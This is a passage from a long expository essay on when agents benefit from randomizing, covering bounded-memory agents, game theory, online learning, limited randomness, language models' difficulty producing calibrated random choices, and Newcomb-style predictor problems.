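The gain comes from the quarter of cycles in which he stays in A after the first rainy day and moves to B after the second, which makes him right on all three days. No deterministic rule with two states can do this, because he would have to react differently to the two rainy days while being in the same state and seeing the same weather. With a third state he could count the days and always be right without the coin, which would raise his score by another quarter.

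The mayor tosses coins only when he changes state. Kalai and Solan show that random state changes are enough in any "separable" environment, where the agent's actions don't affect what happens later. In each state, the mayor should always take the umbrella if more than half of the days he spends there are rainy in the long run, and never take it if fewer than half are. Choosing at random could only mix a better action with a worse one. The driver on the highway has to randomize his actions because exiting changes where he will be next.

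Even in separable environments, randomness often doesn't help. If the weather repeats a pattern of three rainy days and one sunny day, no random rule with two states beats taking the umbrella every day. In another of Kalai and Solan's towns, 197 days of rain alternate with 168 days of sun. The mayor can dress for yesterday's weather and be wrong twice a year, and randomness can't improve on that.

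Kalai and Solan left open the general question of when the best rule is random. Monte and Said (2010), in *Learning in Hidden Markov Models with Bounded Memory*, answer it for an agent that receives signals about a hidden state that can change over time. They show that the best symmetric memory rule may be deterministic, unlike the best rule in Hellman and Cover's problem. One reason to expect a difference is that the coin in Hellman and Cover's problem never changes. If it did, a machine that rarely left its end states would adjust slowly.

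### Controllers for hidden worlds

In most POMDPs the agent's actions do affect the world, and a small finite-state controller may need to randomize both its actions and its state changes. In a longer version of the driver's problem, he passes up to ten identical exits and only the tenth leads home. A deterministic controller with fewer than ten internal states never gets him there. It receives the same observation at every exit, so once it has used all its states without taking an exit, it returns to an earlier state and never takes one.

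With coins, a smaller controller can count approximately. Suppose it has k internal states in a row. In every state but the last, the car passes the exit and then moves on to the next state with probability k/10. In the last state, it takes each exit with probability k/10. The chance of getting home is

| Internal states | Chance of taking the tenth exit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 6.0% |
| 5 | 12.3% |
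| 9 | 34.9% |
| 10 | 100% |

The tenth state makes every coin unnecessary and nearly triples the chance of success.

More generally, in any POMDP with discounting and a finite number of actions and observations, a large enough deterministic controller can get as close as desired to the best possible expected reward. The best policy based on beliefs is deterministic, and the controller can follow it for a fixed number of steps by remembering everything it has seen. With γ = 0.9, rewards more than 44 steps away make up less than 1% of the total weight. If there are two possible observations at each step, a plan that covers every sequence for 44 steps has about 18 trillion internal states. Storing the current state would take only 44 bits, but the controller's rules would have to specify what to do in every state. A small stochastic controller may earn less reward, but it needs far fewer rules.

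### Patrols

Some tasks set a condition on an endless run instead of giving rewards to add up. Suppose a guard in a hall with n rooms around it has to keep visiting all of them forever. If he is deterministic and has no memory, he always goes to the same room. With n internal states, he can visit the rooms in order. He can also choose a room at random each time, which needs no memory and, with probability 1, takes him to every room infinitely often.

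This is a case of a general theorem. A Muller objective lists sets of places, and the agent succeeds if the places it keeps returning to are exactly one of those sets. *Trading memory for randomness* (Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger, 2004) proves that in an MDP, every such objective has an optimal random policy without memory. It also proves that when there is an opponent, random strategies without memory are enough to win with probability 1 for objectives where visiting additional places never does harm. The patrol is one of these objectives, but it would not be if the guard also had to stay out of a certain room from some point on.

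The guard who alternates does better if the time between visits matters. With two rooms, he never visits the same room twice in a row. The guard with the coin has a 1/1,024 chance of skipping a given room ten times in a row, and over an endless patrol he will do so infinitely often. If the task sets a deadline for each visit, the guard with the coin needs a memory or a timer.

Randomness can even replace infinite memory. *Trading Infinite Memory for Uniform Randomness in Timed Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Prabhu, 2008) studies games in which players also choose when to move. It finds that randomization simplifies the strategies a player needs, but doesn't let the player win from any position where they would otherwise lose. Randomness can't always replace infinite memory, however. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) considers worlds with infinitely many states and a standard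 family of goals about what recurs forever. For each of these goals, if a random strategy with finite memory is good enough, so is a deterministic one with no memory. Otherwise, the goal requires infinite memory, even with randomness.

### Eight kinds of agent

In these examples, a deterministic agent can replace a random one if it does as well at the task. A stricter test requires every possible course of events to have the same probability under both agents, whatever anyone else does. Main and Randour apply this test to the eight kinds of finite-memory agent, from DDD to RRR, where the letters show whether the start, the actions and the state changes, in that order, are deterministic (D) or random (R). The agents may have any finite number of internal states and can see their own actions.

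Three of the eight kinds turn out to be equally powerful, which leaves six classes. A ticket inspector who decides each day whether to check passengers can illustrate the differences:

| Class | What is random | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DDD | Nothing | Checks every other day |
| RDD | Start | Tosses a coin once, then checks every day or never |
| DRD | Actions | Tosses a fresh coin every day |
| RRD | Start and actions | Tosses a coin once to decide whether to be a daily coin-tosser or never check |
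| DDR | State changes | Makes a new decision of that kind after each check |
| RRR, DRR, RDR | State changes, plus start, actions or both | All of the above |

Each of the first four classes can do everything the previous one can, and more. For example, an RDD agent can't reproduce a daily coin toss, because that requires drawing at random from infinitely many plans and the agent has only finitely many.

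The RRD inspector separates RRD from DRD. With probability 1/2 he never checks, and otherwise he checks each day with probability 1/2. As days pass without a check, a passenger becomes more confident that none will come. The probability the passenger assigns to a check is 1/4 on the first day, then 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on. It never reaches zero, even though the probability that no check ever comes is 1/2.

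A DRD inspector can't imitate this. His starting state and state changes are fixed, so his past actions determine his present state, and that state sets the chance of a check. With finitely many states, he has only finitely many such chances. If every chance he uses is above zero, the smallest is too, and a check is certain to come eventually. He would need infinitely many states to keep lowering the chance forever.

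DDR falls outside this sequence. The inspector in the example takes the day after each check off and then enters a new internal lottery, which may end his checks for good. An RRD inspector can't do this indefinitely. Each of his internal states leads to only one next state, so the number of states he might be in, given his actions so far, never grows. Every check rules out the possibility that he had already stopped for good, and after enough checks that possibility no longer exists. Random state changes create new uncertainty after each check. But a DDR inspector always does the same thing on his first day, so he can't imitate the RDD inspector, who tosses a single coin before he starts.

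Main and Randour also work out how much memory it takes to move randomness from one part of an agent to another. If the actions and state changes are random, removing the random start takes one extra state. The agent uses this state only for the first step, where it averages over all the states it might have started in.

To remove random actions instead, the agent can draw its next action in advance, when it changes state, and store the result. It doesn't yet know which situation it will observe, so it has to store a table with an action for each one. In one of Main and Randour's examples, the agent chooses evenly between two actions in the first situation and among three in the second, and in the third it takes the three actions with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. There are 18 possible tables, but the agent needs only four if it uses the same random number between 0 and 1 for all three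 situations, because the table changes only when that number passes 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. In general, removing random actions from an agent with n states, s situations and a actions requires at most n(s(a − 1) + 1) states.

Replacing one random draw at the start with fresh draws along the way can require far more memory, because the agent has to keep track of which of its original plans are still consistent with what it has done. Main and Randour construct a case in which an agent that randomly chooses among n plans at the start uses n internal states, while an agent that randomizes only its actions needs at least 2ⁿ − 1, or 1,023 for ten plans.

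Random state changes are the only kind of randomness that can't always be replaced by randomness elsewhere in the agent, however much finite memory it has. An agent with random state changes can do without either a random start or random actions, but it sometimes needs one of them, because with neither its first action would be fixed.

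## Opponents who try to predict the agent

The agents in the last two sections used coins to make up for missing memory. An agent that remembers everything may still need a coin if somebody is trying to predict it.

### Matching pennies and penalty kicks

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. The matcher wins 1 from his opponent if the choices agree and loses 1 to her if they differ. If he follows a deterministic plan for 100 rounds, an opponent who knows the plan can win all 100. This is true however complicated the plan is, and even if it depends on earlier rounds, because she has seen those rounds too and can work out his next choice. If he instead tosses a fair coin before every round, he breaks even on average whatever she does, even if she knows his method.

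A penalty kick has a similar structure with unequal payoffs. Suppose the kicker scores with these probabilities, with left and right as he sees them:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 40% | 90% |
| Kicker shoots right | 90% | 60% |

The kicker's best fixed plan against a keeper who can predict him is to shoot right, which scores 60% of the time. If the kicker could predict the keeper instead, he would score 90% of the time. This gap disappears when both randomize. If the kicker shoots left with probability 0.375, he scores 71.25% of the time whichever way the keeper dives. If the keeper dives left with probability 0.375, the kicker scores 71.25% of the time wherever he shoots. Either player could announce his probabilities before the match and lose nothing, as long as he kept the result of each draw secret.

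The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such probabilities exist whenever two players have finitely many pure strategies and one player's gain is the other's loss. If V(x, y) is the first player's expected payoff when the players use mixed strategies x and y, then

max over x of [min over y of V(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of V(x, y)].

On the left, the first player commits to a mixed strategy before the second player chooses, and on the right the order is reversed. The two sides are equal by the minimax theorem, and the number they share is the value of the game. With pure strategies alone, the left side can be smaller, for example 60% when the right side is 90%.

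By the averaging argument, some fixed seed does at least as well as a random draw, provided the opponent doesn't change his behavior in response. Against a keeper who always dives left 37.5% of the time, left and right score equally often, so the kicker loses nothing by always choosing the same side. But a keeper who responds to the policy will change his dives once the kicker fixes his seed, and the kicker's success rate will fall to 60% or 40%. The kicker therefore needs to randomize against this kind of keeper.

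With this protection, the agent scores less than it could against a weaker opponent. If a keeper dives left half the time out of habit, a kicker who always shoots right scores 75% of the time, while one who randomizes still scores 71.25%.

### Algorithms and their worst inputs

In 1977 the computer scientist Andrew Yao applied the minimax theorem to a game in which one player picks an algorithm and the other picks its input. Yao's principle is that, with finitely many algorithms and inputs, the expected running time of the best randomized algorithm on its worst input equals the average running time of the best deterministic algorithm on inputs from the hardest distribution.

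Yudkowsky's lock has 160,000 combinations. Someone who tries them all in a random order needs about 80,000 tries on average, whatever the combination. No other random method can average fewer than 80,000 tries on every combination. If the owner sets the lock uniformly at random, every fixed order takes at least 80,000 tries on average. A random method picks among fixed orders at random, so it also takes at least 80,000 on average, and there must be some combination for which its average is at least that high.

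The two sides of this equation describe Yudkowsky's deterministic algorithm and Aaronson's random one. For the hardest distribution of inputs, some deterministic algorithm takes no more steps on average than the best random algorithm takes on its worst input. But an opponent who knows the deterministic algorithm can give it the input it handles worst. If it tries a lock's combinations in a fixed order, for example, the opponent can choose the last one.

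### Following experts

An agent can also face an opponent for many rounds without knowing the payoffs in advance. For example, in the weighted majority algorithm's task, a learner predicts yes or no in each round with advice from N experts. Suppose an opponent declares the right answer after each prediction. The learner's regret after T rounds is its number of mistakes minus the best expert's.

The opponent can predict a deterministic learner's answer in each round and declare the other answer right, so the learner is wrong in all T rounds. If one expert always says yes and another always says no, one of them is right at least half the time, so the learner's regret is at least T/2. The regret can be larger when the learner has to follow one expert and each expert has a separate loss. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that the opponent can then assign a loss of 1 to whichever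 expert the learner follows and 0 to the rest. The learner's total loss is T, while at least one of the N experts has a total loss of no more than T/N.

Randomized weighted majority, which follows an expert at random with probability proportional to weight, does much better. Suppose it multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by 1 − ε instead of halving it. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the learner's expected number of mistakes M satisfies

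M ≤ (1 + ε) m + (ln N)/ε.

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves this by tracking the total weight, which starts at N if each expert begins with a weight of 1. If the learner has probability q of being wrong in some round, the experts who are wrong hold a fraction q of the weight, so the total is multiplied by 1 − εq, which is at most e^(−εq). After all the rounds, the total is at most N e^(−εM) and at least the best expert's weight, (1 − ε)^m. Taking logarithms and using −ln(1 − ε) ≤ ε + ε² for small ε gives the bound.

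Since m is at most T, choosing ε = √(ln N / T) keeps the regret below 2√(T ln N). With 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 333 mistakes, whereas an opponent can force a regret of 5,000 or more on a deterministic learner. Over a million rounds the bound is 3,330 mistakes, so the bound per round falls from 3.3% to 0.33%.

Yao's principle can be used to show that no learner can improve on the order √(T log N). If fair coins decide the right answers and all the experts' answers, every learner is wrong half the time on average, but the luckiest of N experts makes fewer mistakes by an amount of order √(T log N).

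For yes-or-no answers, randomizing at most halves the expected number of mistakes. When the deterministic learner is wrong, at least half the weight is on the wrong answer, so the random learner has at least an even chance of being wrong too. If the best expert is wrong 30% of the time, the random learner's error rate approaches 30% in a long game, while the deterministic learner's can be close to 60%. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) notes that this factor of two is why only randomized learners can have regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

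The proof depends only on the probabilities in each round, so the opponent may know the algorithm, the weights and every earlier draw. The learner only has to hide the current draw. A learner that can divide its stake doesn't need a random draw at all. For example, an investor who spreads her money over N funds in proportion to their weights suffers exactly the average loss in the proof.

In an adversarial bandit problem, an opponent sets the losses, and the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. The deterministic index and upper-confidence rules for bandits assume that an option's past losses help predict its future ones, which an opponent can prevent. Exp3, a standard random method, divides each loss it observes by the probability with which it chose that option. For example, it records a loss of 1 as 10 if the option had a 10% chance of being chosen, and it records 0 for the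 options it didn't choose. The recorded losses are then correct on average for every option, and the randomness also hides the learner's choice from the opponent. Exp3's regret is of order √(TN log N) over T rounds with N options.

### How many random bits are enough

In matching pennies, a matcher who tosses a fair coin each round needs n random bits for n rounds. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) analyzes what happens if he has fewer. Suppose he has a 60-bit random seed for 100 rounds, and his opponent knows his method but not the seed. She can list all 2⁶⁰ possible seeds, cross out those that don't fit his choices so far, and play against the move that most of the remaining seeds would produce next.

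If a fraction p of the remaining seeds lead to the same choice, she wins with probability p and gains 2p − 1 on average. She also learns an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits about the seed from his choice. The two always add up to at least 1. When the seeds are evenly split, she gains nothing on average but learns a full bit, and when they all agree, she is certain to win but learns nothing. Over 100 rounds the total is at least 100. She can learn at most 60 bits about the seed, so her expected winnings are at least 40, equivalent to winning 70 rounds and losing 30.

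In general, a player with n(1 − γ) random bits can lose γ per round. Budinich and Fortnow also show that two players can reach a γ-equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither can gain more than γ per round by switching, exactly when each has at least n(1 − γ) random bits. For example, they can choose at random until their bits run out and then play fixed sequences in which each wins equally often.

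This attack takes enormous computing power, since 2⁶⁰ is about 10¹⁸. If both players must run in polynomial time, much shorter seeds may be safe. Budinich and Fortnow prove that for any δ above 0 and large enough n, n^δ random bits are enough for nearly perfect play over n rounds if and only if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. With δ = 0.5, a million rounds would take 1,000 random bits.

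If one-way functions exist, each player can feed a short seed to a secure pseudorandom generator and play its output. An opponent limited to polynomial time then can't win noticeably more than half the rounds, because otherwise her method would distinguish the output from true randomness, which no polynomial-time test can do. Without one-way functions, there are no secure generators, so some fast method can predict the next choice better than chance.

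Under a further assumption about hard problems, a player can manage with even fewer random bits, a number proportional to log n, against an opponent who has less computing time. Discounting also reduces the number of bits needed, because late rounds hardly count. If each round is worth 10% less than the one before, two players who toss coins for 66 rounds and are completely predictable afterwards can lose no more than 0.01 in total from the predictable rounds.

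*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends these results to every two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires randomness. Against an opponent with unlimited computing power, the number of random bits a player needs grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If one-way functions don't exist, the same is true against an opponent limited to polynomial time, because she can gradually reconstruct the seed from the player's moves. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, but Hubáček and colleagues call the question of whether they do the major open problem in cryptography.

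When players can gain from cooperating, a fixed number of random bits can be enough for any number of rounds. This holds if each player has an equilibrium that gives him more than the lowest payoff the others could force on him. The players can then follow a predictable schedule, because anyone who leaves it would lose a better payoff later. That threat doesn't work in a zero-sum game, where each player's equilibrium payoff is already the lowest the other can force on him.

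### Replacing the coin with private reasons

A kicker at equilibrium is indifferent between left and right, yet he chooses left exactly 37.5% of the time. The economist John Harsanyi explained this in 1973 with his purification theorem. Players may have small private reasons for preferring one action, and these reasons can make a deterministic player look random to everyone else.

Suppose the kicker's ankle makes one side slightly more comfortable than the other on each kick. This gives shooting left an extra value to him of between −0.02 and +0.02 goals, with all values equally likely. The keeper has a similar, independent preference for diving left. Each knows his own preference but not the other's. In equilibrium, the kicker shoots left exactly when his extra value is above 0.0052, which happens on 36.9% of kicks. The keeper dives left exactly when his is above 0.0047, which happens on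 38.2% of kicks.

These rules are consistent with each other. Against a keeper who dives left 38.2% of the time, the kicker scores 70.9% on the left and 71.4% on the right, so he kicks left only if his private preference for that side is worth at least 0.0052. Neither player randomizes, and both nearly always strictly prefer the side they choose. If the range of private preferences is ten times narrower, the two probabilities become 37.4% and 37.6%, and they approach the original 37.5% as the range shrinks to zero. Harsanyi proved that almost every game has this property.

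The kicker's ankle now supplies the randomness that the coin did. Its condition has to vary at random from kick to kick, and the keeper must not be able to see it. If the same side hurts all season, the keeper will learn to expect the other one, and if the kicker limps, the keeper may predict that one shot. Like the weather station that sends whenever the last digit of the temperature is even, the kicker applies a deterministic rule to a varying input. Purification removes the random draw from the agent, but the agent still needs a varying input that its opponent can't observe. A program that faces the same known payoffs in every round has no such input unless somebody supplies one.

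### Rats against a predictor

Animals can outwit a simple predictor by learning how it predicts, without choosing at random. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) tested when rats stop trying to do this. On each trial, a rat chose between a left and a right port and could earn a reward only if a computer had failed to predict its choice. Choosing at random would earn a reward half the time.

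The computer opponent had three versions. The weakest looked for a bias in what the rat did after particular recent choices and rewards, and reacted only if the bias was strong. The second also reacted to smaller biases. The third used boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak clues into one prediction. In their first session against the weakest opponent, rats earned rewards on 41.6% of trials. The same choices would have earned rewards on only 34.4% of trials against the second opponent and 30.6% against the third. With practice, some rats reached 60% against the weakest opponent, which is better than random play and shows that they were predicting what it would do.

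Against the third opponent, the rats seemed to give up on prediction. To test this, Tervo and colleagues secretly changed the task so that the sequence left-left-right always earned a reward. Repeating it perfectly would earn a reward on 33% of trials, while random choices would earn one on about 16%. At first, rats that had faced the third opponent made the winning sequence by chance about as often as the others. By the third session, rats that had faced the second opponent earned rewards on 23.8% of trials, but those that had faced the third earned them on only 14.5%, apparently because they were ignoring the results of their choices.

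The experimenters also temporarily silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain area involved in modelling the environment. This raised the rats' reward rate against the second opponent from 44.5% to 47.6%, because their attempts to outguess it had made them more predictable. Silencing the area made no difference against the third opponent. Reducing the area's supply of noradrenaline let rats that had faced the third opponent learn the left-left-right sequence after all.

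Rats in this state earned about 48% against the third opponent, slightly but reliably less than random play would. Tervo and colleagues can't tell whether the rats used a slightly biased random process or an imperfect pseudorandom one, though the difference hardly matters for beating this opponent. They also note that no experiment could prove that the choices were truly random.

People also resort to randomness under pressure. In *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, players of a competitive game chose more randomly after a loss. Those who did so most were less successful overall, although their randomness would limit their losses against a strong opponent. Similarly, a kicker who randomizes against a keeper with predictable habits gives up the chance to exploit those habits but is protected against a keeper who could predict his kicks.

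### Language models that know the odds

A language model normally draws each token, a small piece of text, at random from a probability distribution. This randomness determines its wording but doesn't necessarily give its decisions the right probabilities. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked three Gemini models to act as a security guard who inspects one of four servers. The instructions said that an attacker would adapt to the guard's habits and that each server should have an equal chance of inspection. With equal chances, the attacker would succeed 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate requests, the models neglected at least one server so badly that an attacker who noticed would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

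Making the token draws more random didn't fix such biases. Some of the problem seems to come from post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. When Gu and colleagues asked the assistant Qwen3-8B for a random digit without letting it reason first, it put 97% of the probability on two of the ten digits. Before post-training, the model gave each digit between 5% and 14%.

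A model can fail to mix because it chooses the wrong probabilities or because it can't carry them out. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tests six recent models to separate these causes. In its version of matching pennies, the matcher wins a larger prize for matching on one side than on the other. At equilibrium she should still choose each side half the time, because her probabilities have to keep the opponent indifferent and the opponent's prizes haven't changed. When the large prize was eight times the base prize, the models chose the side with the large prize between 95% and 99.7% of the time. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, 96% of human players also chose that side.

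Foster also read some of the models' reasoning. In each of 48 replies from three models, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. One reply included the explanation "But since I have to pick one." *Failure to Mix* (2025) had found the same gap between calculating a mixed strategy and playing it.

In a second task, which had no opponent, Foster told the models what probability to give each option, from 1% to 99%. Without a random number tool, they nearly always picked the more likely option. When they could see their earlier choices, they made a different error. Told to give both options equal probability, Gemma 4 chose each exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, so an opponent who had counted the first nine choices would have known the tenth. A fair coin would split evenly in only about 12 of 48 sequences.

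Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between how often they chose an option and how often they should have:

| Model | Given probabilities, no tool | Given probabilities, with tool | Matching pennies, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
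| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 |

With the tool, every model carried out the given probabilities about as accurately as the number of trials allowed. The game was harder because the models had to decide for themselves when to randomize. Gemma 4 used the tool in only 7% of its decisions when the large prize was four or eight times the base prize. An opponent who had studied earlier choices could earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the models, but Foster found no reliable gain against Haiku and Luna. He suggests giving the model both the probabilities and the tool when the right probabilities are known.

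*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) describes a method that needs no tool. The model is told to write a random string first and then calculate its choice from the string. Many models add up the character codes and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. This works even if the characters are biased. Suppose there are two options and each character independently has an odd code with probability 0.7. The probability that the sum of ten codes is odd is then within 0.01 percentage points of one half.

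The method made a large difference to five models from 2024 and 2025. When Misaki and Akiba asked GPT-4o for heads 30% of the time and tails 70%, it answered tails all 1,000 times. With the string, the distance between its answers and the target distribution fell by 92%, by a standard measure. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well on this task as an ordinary pseudorandom generator. In rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns, a model roughly broke even when it used the method, but lost when it was only told to choose randomly. However, small models often get the arithmetic wrong, and a model that uses only the first character of its string keeps that character's bias.

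A deterministic function turns the string into a choice, so the randomness has to come from how the model samples the string's tokens. If the model always took its most likely token, the same prompt would produce the same string and the same choice every time. Putting a random number in the prompt avoids this. Gu and colleagues find that Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters can convert such a number into a uniformly random digit, but converting it into a draw from a normal distribution requires 8 billion.

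Letting a model write and run its own code is not always a reliable way to get random numbers. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Gemini models wrote programs that called a standard random number function, but the system that ran them appeared to start from the same seed each time, so separate requests gave the same results. Telling the models to take the seed from the current time helped those that followed the instruction, but requests that arrived at almost the same moment could still get similar seeds and favour the same numbers.

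## Accurate predictors, self-reference and identical copies

A goalkeeper predicts a kicker by studying his past shots. Other predictors have the agent's program, or a good model of it. These predictors are not always opponents, and some reward the agent for being predictable.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. He can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that he would take only that one, and otherwise has left it empty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the dilemma as a conflict between dominance and expected utility. Dominance favors taking both boxes, because that adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. Expected utility favors taking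 only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always get the million.

In a note, the philosopher Robert Nozick, who published the problem in 1969, ruled out tossing a coin to outwit the predictor. If the predictor expects the agent to randomize, it leaves the opaque box empty, so an agent who tosses a fair coin gets $500 on average. The same rule applies to an agent who bases the choice on the colour of the next object he sees.

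Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a predictor that knows the agent's probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The agent takes the opaque box either way, so his expected payoff is

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 1. The coin doesn't help him even without Nozick's rule. A predictor that could foresee the draw would give him the same expected payoff.

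The coin does help against a predictor that rounds, for example by filling the box whenever p is above one half. An agent with p = 0.51 gets $1,000,490 on average, and one with p = 0.501 gets $1,000,499. No policy is best, because lowering p toward one half always gains a little more. Bell and colleagues mostly avoid such cases by assuming that small changes in the agent's probabilities have small effects, which guarantees that a best policy exists. They consider this assumption realistic because a predictor can estimate the probabilities by sampling the agent's choices.

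### Death in Damascus

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discuss a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death had an appointment with him all along. Gibbard and Harper build a decision problem on this story. The man knows that Death works from an appointment book, and that he will die only if it names the city he is in. The book is based on very reliable predictions.

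Under causal decision theory, an agent ranks actions by what they would cause. The man's journey can't change the book, so he treats the probability d that Death will be in Damascus as fixed. He expects to survive with probability 1 − d if he stays and d if he leaves. But once he decides to leave, he has reason to think Death will be in Aleppo, so staying looks better, and the reverse happens if he decides to stay. *Cheating Death in Damascus* therefore calls the traditional solutions unstable. The man stops having a reason to switch only at d = 1/2, where he considers himself equally likely to choose either city, so some causal decision theorists turn to mixtures.

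A causal decision theorist still sees no advantage in tossing a coin. For any fixed d, a fair coin gives him a survival chance of ½(1 − d) + ½d = ½, and the better of the two cities gives at least as much. This is the averaging argument again, which assumes a fixed environment. The blog post *Dicing with death* discusses a case by Arif Ahmed in which this reasoning lowers the man's chance of survival. For a small fee, he can let a coin choose his city, and Death can't predict how it will land. If he is undecided, he expects to survive half the time in either city, so the coin seems not worth the fee. But if he refuses it, Death is almost certainly waiting for him, while the toss would have cut his chance of dying to one half.

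The coin looks much better if the man evaluates whole policies. Suppose he stays in Damascus with probability p. Death knows p but not the result of the draw, and goes to Damascus with probability p. The man then survives with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2 and zero for both deterministic policies. If Death could foresee the draw, no policy would save him. In Newcomb's problem, the secrecy of the draw didn't matter because the agent did best by being predictable.

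### Mixed decisions without coins

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) proposes a kind of mixed decision that involves no coin. His example is Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He puts the probability that he is one at 0.01, so pressing seems worth 8.9. But pressing would be strong evidence that he is a psychopath. If he were sure he was going to press, he would raise that probability to 0.9, and pressing would be worth −89.

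Arntzenius has Johnny change his mind gradually. While pressing looks better, he becomes more confident that he will press, which makes him more worried about being a psychopath. He regards people who don't press as certainly not psychopaths, so if x is his probability of pressing, the value of pressing is

−100 × 0.9x + 10 × (1 − 0.9x) = 10 − 99x.

He has no reason to adjust further when this is 0, which happens at x = 10/99, or about 10%. With finitely many actions and situations, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a resting point exists as long as his estimates change continuously. A predictor that follows Nozick's rule breaks this condition, because it treats an agent who is certain to take one box very differently from one who is almost certain to. Arntzenius doubts that a physical predictor could react so abruptly.

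The 10% is Johnny's belief about what he will do. Arntzenius rejects the reading on which Johnny leaves the choice to a chance device, because people rarely have one that they can set to any probability. Someone who had such a device would also face a different problem, because each setting would be an extra option. Arntzenius admits that his view is odd, since it judges an agent's beliefs about his actions instead of the actions. Zollman would not count Johnny's belief as a mixed strategy, because he requires that an agent who randomizes choose to be less certain than he could be.

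The difference matters to the man in Damascus because being evenly unsure where he will go leaves him with no regrets, but Death can still predict where he actually goes. He improves his chances only if he tosses a coin that Death can't predict. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects that in many of these cases Arntzenius's proposal depends on an incorrect calculation of expected utility. He tentatively defends a proposal by James Joyce that also has the agent deliberate in stages.

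### Learning to face a predictor

Bell and colleagues ask what happens when a program learns by trial and error in such an environment. They describe a self-driving car that drives cautiously on some days and aggressively on others. If other drivers don't know how it will drive that day, caution may do better. But once the car is common and known to be cautious, people cut in front of it. Its reward then depends on its policy as well as its current action.

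The learners they study estimate a value for each action. An ε-greedy learner, like DQN, takes the action with the highest estimate except on a small share of trials, when it picks at random. A softmax learner randomizes with the same exponential formula as an entropy-regularized agent and gradually lowers its temperature. If the learner never stops exploring and its policy converges, that policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that the environment is responding to that policy. If another action were better, its estimate would eventually be higher and the learner would move away from the policy.

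| Problem | Best policy and its reward | Ratifiable policy and its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with a prize of 10 in the opaque box and 5 in the other | Always one box: 10 | Always both boxes: 5 |
| Death in Damascus, with survival worth 10 | Even mix: 5 | Even mix: 5 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same probabilities, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10 | Always the same move: 0 | Even mix: −3 |

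In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes on any given day pays 5 more than taking one. A learner that keeps exploring will find this out, so it can't settle on taking one box, but a learner that stops exploring could, because it may never find out.

In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy learner can't settle on a policy because it always strongly favours one city. If it explores 1% of the time and Death knows its current probabilities, the learner survives on about 2% of days (2 × 0.01 × 0.99), even if it spends half the year in each city.

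A softmax learner can do better. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. An agent that goes to Aleppo with probability p has an expected reward of 20p − 15p², which is five times the absent-minded driver's formula. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is p = 2/3. The learner reliably found this policy when its temperature fell slowly enough.

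Slow cooling isn't always enough to make a learner's policy settle. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which only the even mix is ratifiable, but a softmax learner close to it learns to mix less evenly. They prove that its policy almost surely never settles. In the rock-paper-scissors game, always playing rock would draw every time, but a learner that does this finds that paper beats rock and switches. In their experiments, the learners kept moving between the three actions in longer and longer cycles. Assigning values to whole policies instead of individual actions would avoid these failures in principle, but it is unclear how practical that is.

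### Programs that ask about themselves

Two deterministic programs that play matching pennies with access to each other's source code can't both predict the other's move correctly. If they did, the program about to lose would switch its move, which would make the other's prediction wrong. Simulation doesn't help, because each program would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end.

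*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) resolves this with an idealized device called an oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether a program M outputs 1 with probability above p, even if M itself uses the oracle. The answer must be yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random.

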